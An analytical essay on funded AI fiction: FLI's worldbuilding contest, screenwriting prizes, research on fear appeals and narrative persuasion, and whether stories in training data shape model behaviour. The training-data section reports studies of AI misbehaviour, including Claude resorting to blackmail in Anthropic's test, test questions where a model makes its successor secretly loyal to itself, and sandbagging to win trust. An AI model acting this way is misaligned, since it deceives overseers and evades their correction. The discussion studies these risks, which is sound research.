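Mako Yass, a New Zealander with a background in programming and philosophy, won first prize for a world called To Light. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) describes dove-shaped drones in this world handing out free sachets of an AI-designed medicine that prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. People can upload their minds, and everyone owns a share of the world's resources.

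In Yass's world, AI developers agree to let others inspect their systems before release, using tests that reveal what a system really intends and expects to happen. These tests directly address the treacherous turn, as if the child in Ajeya Cotra's analogy could read the minds of the people applying to run the company. But inventing a test that a clever system couldn't fool would solve a large part of the alignment problem, and Yass has to assume that someone has done it.

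Peace Through Prophecy, which won a second prize, relies more on politics. Jackson Wagner, who entered it with collaborators, summarizes it in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. In this world, governments start using AI research tools and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices estimate how likely those events are. Countries that govern themselves better grow faster, so their rivals copy them. By the time AI becomes very dangerous, governments are competent enough to notice and cooperate.

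Governments in Wagner's world act only after a scare. In 2038, American and Chinese military AI systems react to each other's movements in the South China Sea, and for about a day each country believes the other is invading. FLI used much the same danger in *Artificial Escalation*, a year after the contest. In 2040, governments merge the leading AI projects into a single international research effort and suppress advanced work outside it. Researchers are still trying to solve alignment in guarded laboratories in 2045. These measures give them more time, which was enough to answer the contest question because it covered only safety up to that point.

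The other second prize went to seven researchers from two Cambridge centers, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which had made the *Civilization V* mod. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes a supercomputer under Antarctica called Core Central, which directs a network of regional AI systems. These systems are too alien for people to deal with, so friendlier AI systems called Avatars work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

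A United Nations agency checks that Core Central takes account of many cultures' values. But an AI system created the agency, and some of its staff are Avatars, which receive instructions from the network they are supposed to check. The agency would therefore be poor protection if Core Central were misaligned. The team gives more credit to a vast increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s. Governments could plausibly provide that funding, but researchers would still have had to discover something that worked, and the team doesn't say in its summary what it was.

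Hall of Mirrors, a third-place world, mostly avoids the problem by keeping AGI out of practical use. AI systems that are each good at particular tasks transform society instead. The Future of Life Institute describes the result as a deeply unstable world where nothing is as it seems, which shows that the judges interpreted "aspirational" fairly loosely.

### Whether the rules assumed away the hard part

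Readers objected to the rules as soon as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and thought no plausible world could meet the rules. A user called Czynski said that any vision that met them would be a lie, because a truly good future would be strange enough to frighten people and FLI required one that looked familiar.

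Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, had a more useful objection. He didn't mind optimistic stories, but he worried that entrants would get their happy endings by making convenient assumptions about things nobody can control, such as how quickly AI improves or how hard alignment is.

Kokotajlo compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. They would probably write about a less infectious virus, better masks and a public that obeyed every rule. A government that planned around those stories might choose a lockdown strict enough to damage the economy but too weak to stop the virus. He wanted FLI to tell entrants to start from realistic conditions and then show what people could do to reach a good outcome, even if it would be extremely difficult.

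One of the organizers replied that rapid change after AGI wasn't certain. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that the transition would take more than five years. This was a fair answer to anyone who called the rules impossible, but the forecasters still thought a faster transition was about four times as likely.

FLI's better answer was that the contest was meant to give people something to work toward. It edited the announcement to explain that the rules fixed the outcome so that entrants would focus on how the world might avoid wars and catastrophes as AGI arrived. On FLI's podcast, Aguirre compared society to a person with long-term goals, who probably won't get exactly the life she planned but will get closer to it than someone with no plan. He also said parents have to imagine everything that could hurt their children, but won't be great parents if they imagine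 nothing else.

This is a good defense of asking people what they want. It works less well for another of FLI's stated aims, finding policies it might investigate and then campaign for. To copy a policy from an imagined world, FLI would need to know whether the policy produced the happy ending or the author made the problem easy. An organizer largely accepted Kokotajlo's point and agreed that worlds that turn out well through people's choices are more useful than lucky ones. The organizer said FLI would consider changing the rules.

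The finalists' worlds gave Kokotajlo some reason to worry. Many were gloomier about large companies and the climate than Wagner expected, but few were gloomy about alignment, and he thought many contestants didn't realize it was a difficult problem. He admitted that he had made things too easy in his own world, where countries adopt prediction markets with hardly any struggle.

The 2045 end date created another problem. One commenter pointed out that a world heading for an AI takeover in 2050 might look wonderful in 2045, with new inventions every year and no sign that anything was wrong. The commenter expected judges to mark down an entrant who planned this, but judges would have had more trouble with an entrant who did it by accident.

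Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since published a hopeful scenario of its own, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group released it on July 9, 2026, and describes it as a strategy for avoiding catastrophe, not a prediction. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the group still puts the chance of human extinction from misaligned AI at 10% to 30%.

Qubit also describes a poll that Kokotajlo took at a talk to about 100 people, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop AI more safely. The typical answers were three months and one month. A show of hands is weak evidence of what companies would do, but the answers are the kind of starting condition he had wanted FLI to give its entrants. An entrant who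 had one company wait five years for safety research to catch up would then need to explain why its rivals didn't overtake it.

### The Blue Sky scripts

FLI had wanted screenwriters to use the winning worlds. It took a step toward this by supporting the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, which Hollywood, Health & Society ran in 2022 with FLI, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Writers Guild of America East. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, calls it "very much a follow-up initiative" to the worldbuilding contest.

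Entrants wrote the first episode of a television series set between 2045 and 2100, in a future where people would want to live. It could be a comedy or a drama, lasting 30 or 60 minutes. Script Magazine's *Hollywood, Health & Society Announces Contest Call for Script Entries* lists four themes that every script had to include:

- racial equity
- reducing climate change or adapting to it
- progress toward peace
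- the beneficial use of AI

The organizers also wanted viewers to learn along the way how the world had become better, and suggested that writers look at FLI's finalists for inspiration. But a script didn't have to include AGI or explain how anyone controlled it. An AI system that managed a town's electricity would satisfy the rules. FLI's own contest had included at least one question about alignment, but in Blue Sky the topic was optional.

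Four compulsory themes are also a lot for one pilot, which already has to introduce the characters and give viewers a reason to watch the next episode. But the first-round judges, who were experienced television writers and producers, scored the scripts on writing quality as well as the criteria. Experts on the four themes scored them in the second round.

The contest attracted nearly 100 scripts. Hollywood, Health & Society (2022) announced five finalists that October, including a political thriller, an action-adventure and a half-hour comedy-drama. Some finalists already had professional experience, including pilots for Fox and Amazon Studios. Each finalist received a $7,500 fellowship, a mentor and expert advice on revising the script.

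Oriana Schwindt won the $20,000 grand prize in April 2023 for *Merryville*, a murder mystery set in a small Pennsylvania town that has been a model of peace, prosperity and sustainability for 50 years. Schwindt, who called herself "an inveterate doomer and writer of dystopia," entered partly to challenge herself to imagine something better. Her mentor was Neal Baer, a veteran producer who had worked on *ER*, and she told Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) that his suggestions were crucial.

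A murder gives a series about a happy town a plot without making the AI evil or the whole society collapse. But it is hard to use in a contest about hope, because people who watch a lot of mysteries will expect a perfect town to be hiding something. If the town turns out to be rotten, the series becomes another dystopia. Otherwise, the murderer needs a motive that a fair and prosperous society hasn't removed, and viewers might learn more about the society from that motive than from a speech.

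It is unclear whether anyone has since bought or filmed *Merryville* or any of the other four scripts. The contest could help the five writers improve their scripts, but the announced awards didn't include a production deal, and the April 2023 announcement named no studio or network. The timing was also bad, since the screenwriters' strike began about three weeks later. The fellowships and grand prize came to $57,500, enough to pay for little more than a minute of an American television drama costing $3 million an hour.

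### Other attempts to imagine a better future

Arizona State University tried to make science fiction more hopeful before FLI did. Its Project Hieroglyph began with the novelist Neal Stephenson's complaint that the genre had become too gloomy to inspire engineers. Writers worked with scientists and engineers on ambitious but plausible inventions, and the anthology *Hieroglyph* appeared in 2014. Stephenson's story is about a steel tower 20 kilometers high. A tower suits this kind of fiction because readers can see what the characters are trying to build and why it might fall.

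The university turned to AI in 2018 with AI Policy Futures, a yearlong project with the Open Technology Institute, a technology policy group in Washington. The organizers planned to classify the AI systems in existing science fiction, bring writers and policy experts together, and publish new stories and essays. They hoped to use the results to improve decisions about regulating AI. Arizona State University quotes Ed Finn, one of the project's two directors, as saying that people who keep looking over their shoulders for killer robots aren't looking ahead to the outcomes they might want. The other director, Kevin Bankston, wanted the stories to include dark futures as well as bright ones, which left writers freer than the Blue Sky rules did.

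FLI's podcast *Imagine A World* interviewed the creators of eight winning entries from the worldbuilding contest about the reasoning behind their worlds. The first episode, on Peace Through Prophecy, came out on September 5, 2023. FLI stated that it didn't endorse any of the worlds. That position is sensible, since one world gives authority to a central AI and another keeps AGI out of practical use, but it leaves open which future FLI wants people to work toward.

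The Future of Life Institute had hoped for film or television fiction when it launched the contest, but its series *Imagine A World* was a podcast. About two years after its release, the episode about the first-place winner had 78 plays on Zencastr, one of the sites that host the series. Many listeners will have used other apps, so the full audience was probably larger.

The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit founded in 1986 to promote beneficial technology, has since taken over much of this work through a program called Existential Hope. It has run a contest for worlds set in 2045. A team won with Cities of Orare, another world that relies on AI-powered prediction markets. According to the Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*, it also made a free online worldbuilding course with the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In July 2026, FLI's *Foresight Institute*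 (2026) listed a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand the program, nearly five times the prize money of FLI's own contest.

Foresight's AI Futures Challenge of 2026 was smaller and easier to enter. *We're giving away $10K to map AI futures worth building* (Existential Hope, 2026) invited students and beginners to take a 90-minute course and design a world where AI had changed life for the better. The best overall world would win $5,000, and five others would win $1,000 each in categories such as best visuals and best institution. Anyone aged 16 or older could enter by June 30, and entrants could use AI tools.

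The judges for Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* looked for imagination, coherence, hopefulness, and ambition with a traceable path from the present. None of the criteria mentions keeping AI under control, though a judge could ask about it when considering whether the path made sense. The course's online gallery includes Promptopia 2035, where AI is mainly a tool for carrying out complex tasks. Foresight planned to announce the winners in mid-July but seems to have given the results little publicity.

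Foresight has also worked with Elizabeth Cox, a former producer at the educational video maker TED-Ed, to make an animated film about a good future. It follows an auditor of AI systems through an ordinary day in 2035. In *A day in your life in 2035?*, Existential Hope asked viewers what was missing, and one answered that the woman looked lonely. She seems to live and work alone, nobody else appears on her commute, and the children she passes at school each have their own screen. The viewer wondered why, in an ideal future, the children weren't outside playing together.

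## Hope or warning

The viewer who asked why the children in Foresight's film weren't playing outside was comparing an imagined future with a better one, as the makers of hopeful stories want. A film about extinction doesn't invite that comparison, since almost everyone would rather live. Its makers hope to frighten viewers into acting.

FLI has paid for both hopeful stories and warnings. Its 2022 worldbuilding contest required entrants to imagine a future that people would want, while its 2024 contest, Superintelligence Imagined, rewarded them mainly for conveying the danger of superintelligence.

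### The case for each

People who favor warnings start from Emilia Javorsky's point that nobody can reduce a risk they can't imagine. No one has lived through an AI takeover, so a story is the closest most people can come to seeing one. Suzy Shepherd, who made *Writing Doom*, also thought there was already plenty of reassurance about AI.

Hopeful stories could also do harm. People shown a pleasant 2045 might conclude that someone already has the risks of AI under control. Daniel Kokotajlo had a similar worry about the worldbuilding contest. AI companies also benefit from optimism about AI, so writers of hopeful stories may feel like shills, as someone at Stanford's workshop complained.

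Javorsky also argues for hope, as do her colleagues. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Anthony Aguirre said people tend to feel that capitalism and technology determine where society goes and that they can only endure it. He called this a "very disempowered way to look at the world." Anna Yelizarova, who was promoting the contest with him, said that a good future is much harder to imagine than a disaster because imagining one in detail requires answers to some of the world's most pressing problems. Kate Langrall Folb of Hollywood, Health & Society told Scientific American that entertainment offers "very few depictions of a greener, safer, more just future."

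Some psychologists argue that frightening people without offering a remedy makes them give up or ignore the message. Researchers have tested this claim many times, mostly on health messages.

### What frightening messages do

Psychologists call a message that tries to scare people into taking its advice a *fear appeal*. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with a total of 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction, with an effect size of d = 0.29.

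The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.29 means that about 61% of people who saw the frightening message scored above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, contrary to the prediction that people would look away from them. Messages were weaker when they didn't assure people that the remedy worked or that they could carry it out. Such messages had been predicted to backfire, but the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals did.

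*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) looked more closely at the recommended action, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. It distinguished *response efficacy*, whether the action works, from *self-efficacy*, whether the person can do it. In a leaflet, the statement that a vaccine prevents tetanus is about response efficacy, and the statement that getting the vaccine is easy is about self-efficacy.

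| What the message said about whether the remedy works | Comparisons | Effect on intentions and behavior (d) |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing | 60 | 0.18 |
| It may not work | 17 | 0.23 |

Messages that said the remedy works had about twice the effect of messages that didn't mention it. But even messages that cast doubt on the remedy had some effect, so the claim that people give up looks wrong as a general rule. Telling people they were capable of the action made no detectable difference.

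An earlier review by Sheeran and colleagues, summarized by Bigsby and Albarracín, found a much larger effect of 0.98 when interventions raised people's confidence both in the remedy and in themselves. That figure comes from only seven comparisons, and it covers interventions that succeeded in raising confidence, while many messages only try to.

These results favor ending a film about AI with a remedy and a reason for viewers to believe in it. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people had to do only once, which suits a petition. But nobody can honestly promise that a signature will help. Unlike a tetanus vaccine, which protects the person who gets it, signing FLI's petition protects the signer only if governments pass a ban, other countries join and the ban holds.

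The effect also depends on the topic. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analyzed were about health. The effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about environmental and social concerns. At 0.06, about 52% of people would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. AI risk is more like climate change than cancer, because no viewer can avert it alone. The 0.06 figure comes from eleven comparisons, too few to show that warnings about such dangers always fail, but it is a reason to doubt that a film about superintelligence would work as well as a leaflet about preventing cancer.

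The participants were also unlike the general public. About half the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22, and the average sample was 74% female. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better on audiences with more women, so the average effects may overstate how much a film would affect the public.

Neither review shows whether hope works better than fear, because people in the comparison groups saw a milder message, an unrelated one or nothing. The reviews do weaken the claim that warnings are counterproductive. They also suggest that a good warning needs to offer some hope by including a remedy that works. *AI 2027* comes close to this with its second ending, in which humans survive. A story in which everything has already gone well has a different purpose, and its makers would need to test whether it changes what people want or plan for.

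### Stories as training data

Another argument for hopeful stories is that AI systems learn from fiction. In *pretraining*, a company trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, much of it from the internet, that includes novels, film summaries and forum posts about killer robots. The company then uses *post-training* to turn the model into a helpful assistant. If most AI characters in the collection betray people, a model predicting what an AI assistant would do may predict betrayal.

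Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, and some use the word *hyperstition* for a fiction that makes itself true. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers study it. If these researchers are right to worry, cautionary tales such as Gwern's could help cause what they warn against.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first controlled study of the idea. They compared four models that differed only in the amount and kind of text about AI they had learned from. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading commercial systems have.

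The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed almost all discussion of AI, along with text about evil nonhuman minds such as HAL. They trained the other two on ordinary text mixed with about 1% artificial documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Language models wrote these documents as research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plot summaries, among other forms.

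They then tested the models with 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned action and a misaligned one. In a question based on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' instructions or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The artificial documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would spread to new situations.

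The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Text about AI | Situations the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Almost none | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good behavior | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that spread to new situations, while bad examples had a small effect that didn't. Removing discussion of AI helped, but the filter also removed neutral and technical writing, so the result can't show that novels and films were the cause. That discussion also includes AI safety researchers' own papers about deceptive systems.

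Post-training reduced the differences without eliminating them. When also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in later training. But some models given the bad examples only late in training stayed worse after post-training, so the result does not justify adding bad examples to the data.

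The good documents often showed an AI system considering the harmful action, then rejecting it. This has more dramatic potential than a utopia where nobody is tempted, and it lets writers keep the danger in the story.

The study has important limits. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly and still behave badly during a long task with real tools, which these models were too weak to attempt. Training runs were too expensive to repeat, so the researchers couldn't measure how much results vary by chance. Adding good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. But most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the examples only in the last tenth of the initial training, so a company could try this without restarting that training.

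### What Anthropic does with stories

Anthropic has used a similar method on Claude, the chatbot that resorted to blackmail in the company's test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually go. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

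The researchers had a model write stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. They liked stories partly because a narrator can explain why a character does something. In one set of about 12,000 stories, the characters showed good "mental health" by setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Training on such stories together with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AI would have worked.

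Conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma seem to have been more efficient than stories. In separate experiments, the starting rate of misbehavior averaged 22% across three tests. Training the model on examples in which an AI simply refused to misbehave lowered the rate to 15%, and examples in which the AI also discussed its ethics and values lowered it to about 3%. The advice conversations worked best, lowering it to around 1% with about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), a tenth as many as the 12,000 stories. The story experiments had a different starting rate, so the results can't be compared directly, but fiction doesn't look like the obvious first choice.

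Anthropic says it has used these techniques on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that they are only part of the solution. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter public version, notes that training directly on situations like the blackmail test can correct a model's behavior on the test without improving it elsewhere.

The company made a stronger claim about the cause. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes it attributing the blackmail primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The experiments show that good stories reduce blackmail, but not that such text caused it. The explanation is also convenient for an AI company because it shifts some of the blame to novelists, although Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic's own safety training had gaps.

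The model could also have learned blackmail from thrillers about people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training a model on 6,000 stories about human characters, some helpful and some dismissive. Each type of character had an odd habit, such as talking about bees or crows in response to a trigger. The resulting assistant picked up such habits, apparently from the characters it most resembled. If this happens in ordinary training, models could still learn from the many human villains in fiction even if the evil robots were removed.

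*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) makes the still broader claim that even journalism and academic papers use narrative patterns, which models then reproduce. Part of its evidence is that models trained to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This shows that narrow training can have wide effects, but it doesn't test the effect of training on stories.

### Five thousand novels

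Aaron Silverbook wanted to change the balance of stories directly. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guessed that the internet has about a billion words of fiction about AI and that the AI misbehaves in about 70% of it. A model could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, so he calculated that about $7,000 would double the fiction about well-behaved AI. He admitted that any safety plan depending on the internet being nice was doomed, but thought this one was cheap enough to try.

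ACX Grants, a program run by the blogger Scott Siskind, gave the project $5,000 in 2025. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) quotes Siskind's account of how the project began. He and the AI Futures Project had written a skeptical article about hyperstition. It ended by suggesting that someone could solve alignment by writing a few thousand books about good AI, which Siskind thought at the time was a joke.

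The Hyperstition project delivered its 5,000 novels. Silverbook explains in *Silicon Morality Plays* that models are bad at knowing when to end a story, so he gave them existing plots to follow. In one novel, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion that never turns evil.

Hyperstition then produced 40,000 shorter stories about angelic beings that always help people. The plan was to teach a model about these beings and then tell it that it was one of them, to avoid AI's bad reputation. Geodesic Research, the group behind the alignment pretraining study, ran the test. Silverbook reports mildly positive results in *Special Persona Training*, but bluntly repeating that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories. He became more pessimistic about using fiction to shape AI and proposed trying something like *CocoMelon*, a cartoon for toddlers.

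He also suspects that the stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well. *Machining Friction*, a critical essay, argues that literary quality is irrelevant as long as the stories contain a pattern of good behavior for models to learn. Hyperstition has also tried to please human readers, with a contest for AI-written fiction. In *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic called the first results he read "not especially good" and added that the same is true of much human fiction.

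The grant paid for a useful experiment, even if the novels never affect a commercial model. Silverbook estimates that a typical training set contains a trillion words. At 100,000 words each, 5,000 novels would contain 500 million words, or 0.05% of that. Tice and colleagues used about 20 times that share. They also used some of Hyperstition's stories, which is a more reliable way to reach a model than posting them online and hoping a company collects them.

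### What users expect of a chatbot

A study from the MIT Media Lab is easy to confuse with this research, but it concerns users' expectations. Scientific American reports that when people expected a chatbot to be manipulative, they set off a hostile feedback loop and the chatbot behaved that way. Stories about sinister machines could therefore affect how people get along with AI without any retraining of the model. A suspicious user may write suspicious messages, get guarded answers and take them as proof. Someone else could open a new conversation with the same chatbot and find it friendly.

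Catherine Clarke and Murray Shanahan, who advised on *Ex Machina*, found a similar effect when they asked a chatbot to continue a story. Crude instructions produced flat writing, while more refined ones produced more literary prose. In both studies, how people approached the chatbot affected what they got from it.

Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the MIT researchers, draws an optimistic conclusion from the study and asks why science fiction can't give people hope. But the study offers little evidence about whether an AI system is safe. In Anthropic's blackmail test, for example, no suspicious user was provoking Claude. Friendlier expectations could even be dangerous if they led people to trust a system that was deceiving them.

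### Which audience to pay for

For a funder who wants to persuade voters, the evidence best supports a warning with a believable remedy. But the evidence on environmental messages suggests that the effect could be tiny. Before paying to distribute either a frightening film or a hopeful one, a funder would benefit from showing rough versions of both to ordinary viewers. Including an unrelated film for comparison would also show whether either has any effect.

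Engineers and officials have jobs that let them act on the danger, and many have already heard the warning. A story may be more useful to them if it works out how a company could slow down, who would check its claims and what would stop a rival from overtaking it. A cautionary tale can be just as useful if it shows in detail how a system fooled its testers, because an engineer could check for the same trick.

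A funder who wants to influence models doesn't need a screenwriter. At Silverbook's estimated price, the $20,000 grand prize for *Writing Doom* would have paid for more than 8,000 machine-written novels. AI companies can easily pay for their own, and they decide what goes into training. A small funder would probably do more good by paying for independent experiments on which texts influence models and whether the effects last in larger ones.

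Writers also have little reason to give up cautionary tales because of what AI models might learn from them. A company that worries about what its model learns from *The Terminator* can leave the script out of the training data, though the results so far suggest that it would do better to add a few thousand stories in which an AI considers killing someone and decides not to.

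## Did any of it change what was made or believed?

A funder who pays for stories about AI needs the money to change which stories exist or what is in them, and needs those stories to change what people believe. A contest can produce a film that nobody would otherwise have made but that persuades no one, and a consultant can advise on a persuasive series that would have been just as persuasive without her.

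Both are questions about counterfactual effect, but they need different evidence.

A program with too few experts for all its writers could test whether advice changes scripts by choosing at random which writers get an expert. Readers who don't know which writers had help could then compare the finished scripts. No program for AI stories seems to have done this. Comparing drafts from before and after a consultation takes less work and is nearly as good. A writer's own account also helps if it names a particular change, as Alex Garland's does for the Turing test speech in *Ex Machina*. Thanks in the credits are weaker evidence because they show only that the writer and the expert spoke.

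The fair way to test whether a film changes beliefs is to randomly assign people to watch either that film or an unrelated one, then question both groups right afterwards and again some weeks later.

### What the money produced

The table lists the main efforts with known spending or audiences. The fourth column shows whether the organizers have announced a release by a studio, publisher or broadcaster.

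| Effort | Money | Work produced | Commercial release | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | Not disclosed | Short film | None | Over 70 million views claimed |
| *if human: kill()*, 2021 | Not disclosed | Short film | None | Over 10 million views claimed |
| FLI worldbuilding contest, 2022 | Up to $100,000 in prizes | 20 finalist worlds and a podcast | None | 78 plays of one episode on one site |
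| Blue Sky contest, 2022–23 | $57,500 in awards | Five revised pilot scripts | None | None |
| FLI grant to Hollywood, Health & Society, 2023 | $170,000 | Education for writers | No title named | Unknown |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | $70,000 in prizes | 13 featured works | None | About 500,000 views for *Writing Doom* |
| Keep the Future Human contest, 2025 | Over $100,000 in prizes | 24 winning works | None | Unknown |
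| FLI Digital Media Accelerator, from 2025 | $100,000 a month planned | 30 projects by April 2026 | Mostly online video | Varies by creator |
| FLI grant for the AI Narrative Project, 2026 | $250,000 recommended | Too early | Too early | Too early |

No studio or broadcaster has produced a script that can be traced to any of these contests. The organizers would have good reason to announce a sale, so their silence is fairly good evidence that no script has sold.

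A lack of public evidence is a weaker sign that private advice had no effect, because such advice is often confidential and uncredited. An AI safety researcher could have improved a scene in a successful series without anyone outside the writers' room knowing. But an organization that wants donors to fund more of this work needs evidence that its advice made a difference.

*Writing Doom* is the best evidence that a contest changed what was made. Suzy Shepherd made the film to FLI's deadline, so the contest probably caused it to exist. She added the speech about the treacherous turn because an adviser told her it was missing, and few other projects have such a clear record of one person getting a specific idea into a script. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, written by the creator of the video channel The Inside View, puts the film's audience at 500,000 views and guesses that it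 cost less than $20,000. The film reached its audience without a distributor.

No commercial film, series or game from 2023 to 2026 has publicly credited an AI safety organization with its AI story, as far as the organizations' own announcements show. Max Harms, who wrote the novel *Red Heart*, works for such an organization, so his book is not an example of a campaign persuading an outside novelist. The documentary *The AI Doc* comes closer. Its trailer, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, prominently features Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety non-profit Palisade Research. But Ladish was telling viewers about his own field and did not help invent a story.

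The clearest influences on commercial fiction came from writing that had nothing to do with outreach to Hollywood. Garland drew on Murray Shanahan's academic book, and Frank Lantz drew on Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment. Each man found an idea that interested him and used it in a way its author hadn't planned. A funder could reasonably conclude that clear, strange ideas are worth publishing even without a liaison program, but that conclusion ignores the academic books that no screenwriter has read.

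### ChatGPT, the strike and the news

Writers had reasons besides FLI's encouragement to write about AI in these years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and soon anyone with an internet connection could talk to an AI in fluent English. The 2023 screenwriters' strike then drew attention to AI as a threat to writers' own jobs.

ChatGPT was released too late to explain some of the films. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, in which a rogue AI manipulates governments, looked topical when it reached cinemas in July 2023, but filming had begun in 2020. Hollywood was making films about dangerous machines long before AI safety organizations existed, so another one is not evidence that these organizations influenced anybody.

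Timing won't separate these explanations in future either, because a script begun in 2023 might reach an audience in 2025 or 2026 whether a chatbot, a picket line or an expert inspired it. The content might offer better clues. Killer robots and lost jobs are in the news every week, so a writer wouldn't need an expert to think of them. A thriller in which a machine deliberately does badly on a test so that its makers will trust it would suggest that somebody had talked to a researcher or read some of the research. This clue will become less useful as AI companies publish more of their own test results and writers find such ideas in the newspaper.

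### How a story might persuade

Psychologists call absorption in a story *transportation*. A transported reader concentrates on the events, pictures them and feels for the characters, and may have little attention left for arguing with the story. In experiments published in 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a child in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story, including beliefs about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Telling readers that the story was fiction made little difference.

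That result should encourage anyone who wants to persuade people with a film, but worry those who want audiences to end up with accurate beliefs. A single invented murder is not evidence about psychiatric patients in general. Absorption would help a misleading film about AI as much as an accurate one.

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard pooled the experiments on narrative persuasion. They compared people who had followed a story with people who hadn't, and reported the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.17 for beliefs and intentions, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.23 for behavior, although the figure for behavior comes from only five samples.

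If the two groups were the same size, a correlation of 0.17 would put about 63% of the story's audience above the other group's average, slightly more than the 61% for the average fear appeal. That is enough to matter if millions of people watch, but most viewers' beliefs would stay roughly the same.

These averages probably overstate the effect an AI film would have. People in an experiment finish the story because a researcher asked them to, and they usually answer questions soon afterwards. Many of the stories also concern illnesses or social problems that readers already know are real, whereas a film about superintelligence has to persuade viewers that the danger could exist.

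### Two disaster films

On November 20, 1983, ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war and its aftermath in and around Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched. AI safety campaigners often cite it as proof that fiction can alert a country to an extreme danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists it among films that succeeded in making an issue more important to the public and in mobilizing people. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation.

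Drawing attention to an issue is a smaller achievement than changing opinions about it, and surveys at the time suggest the film changed few opinions. A team led by William Adams at George Washington University questioned Americans by telephone before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their views on nuclear policy. People already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, and the film gave them no new reason to prefer one policy over another.

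Ronald Reagan may have been the most important viewer of *The Day After*. He saw it at a private screening and wrote in his diary that it left him depressed. Four years later he signed a major arms treaty with the Soviet Union, but he had disliked nuclear weapons before he saw the film, and many other things happened in between.

Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that AI campaigners could repeat even the film's success. Nobody remembers an AI takeover, whereas people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, so they could connect the film with something real.

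*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change brings on a new ice age within days, is a better comparison because its science was widely mocked. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans about a month after it opened and found that 83% of those who had seen it were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Some of that gap must exist because people already worried about the climate had more reason to go. He also estimated that only about a tenth of American adults had seen the film in a cinema, too few to shift national opinion much even if it had persuaded all of them.

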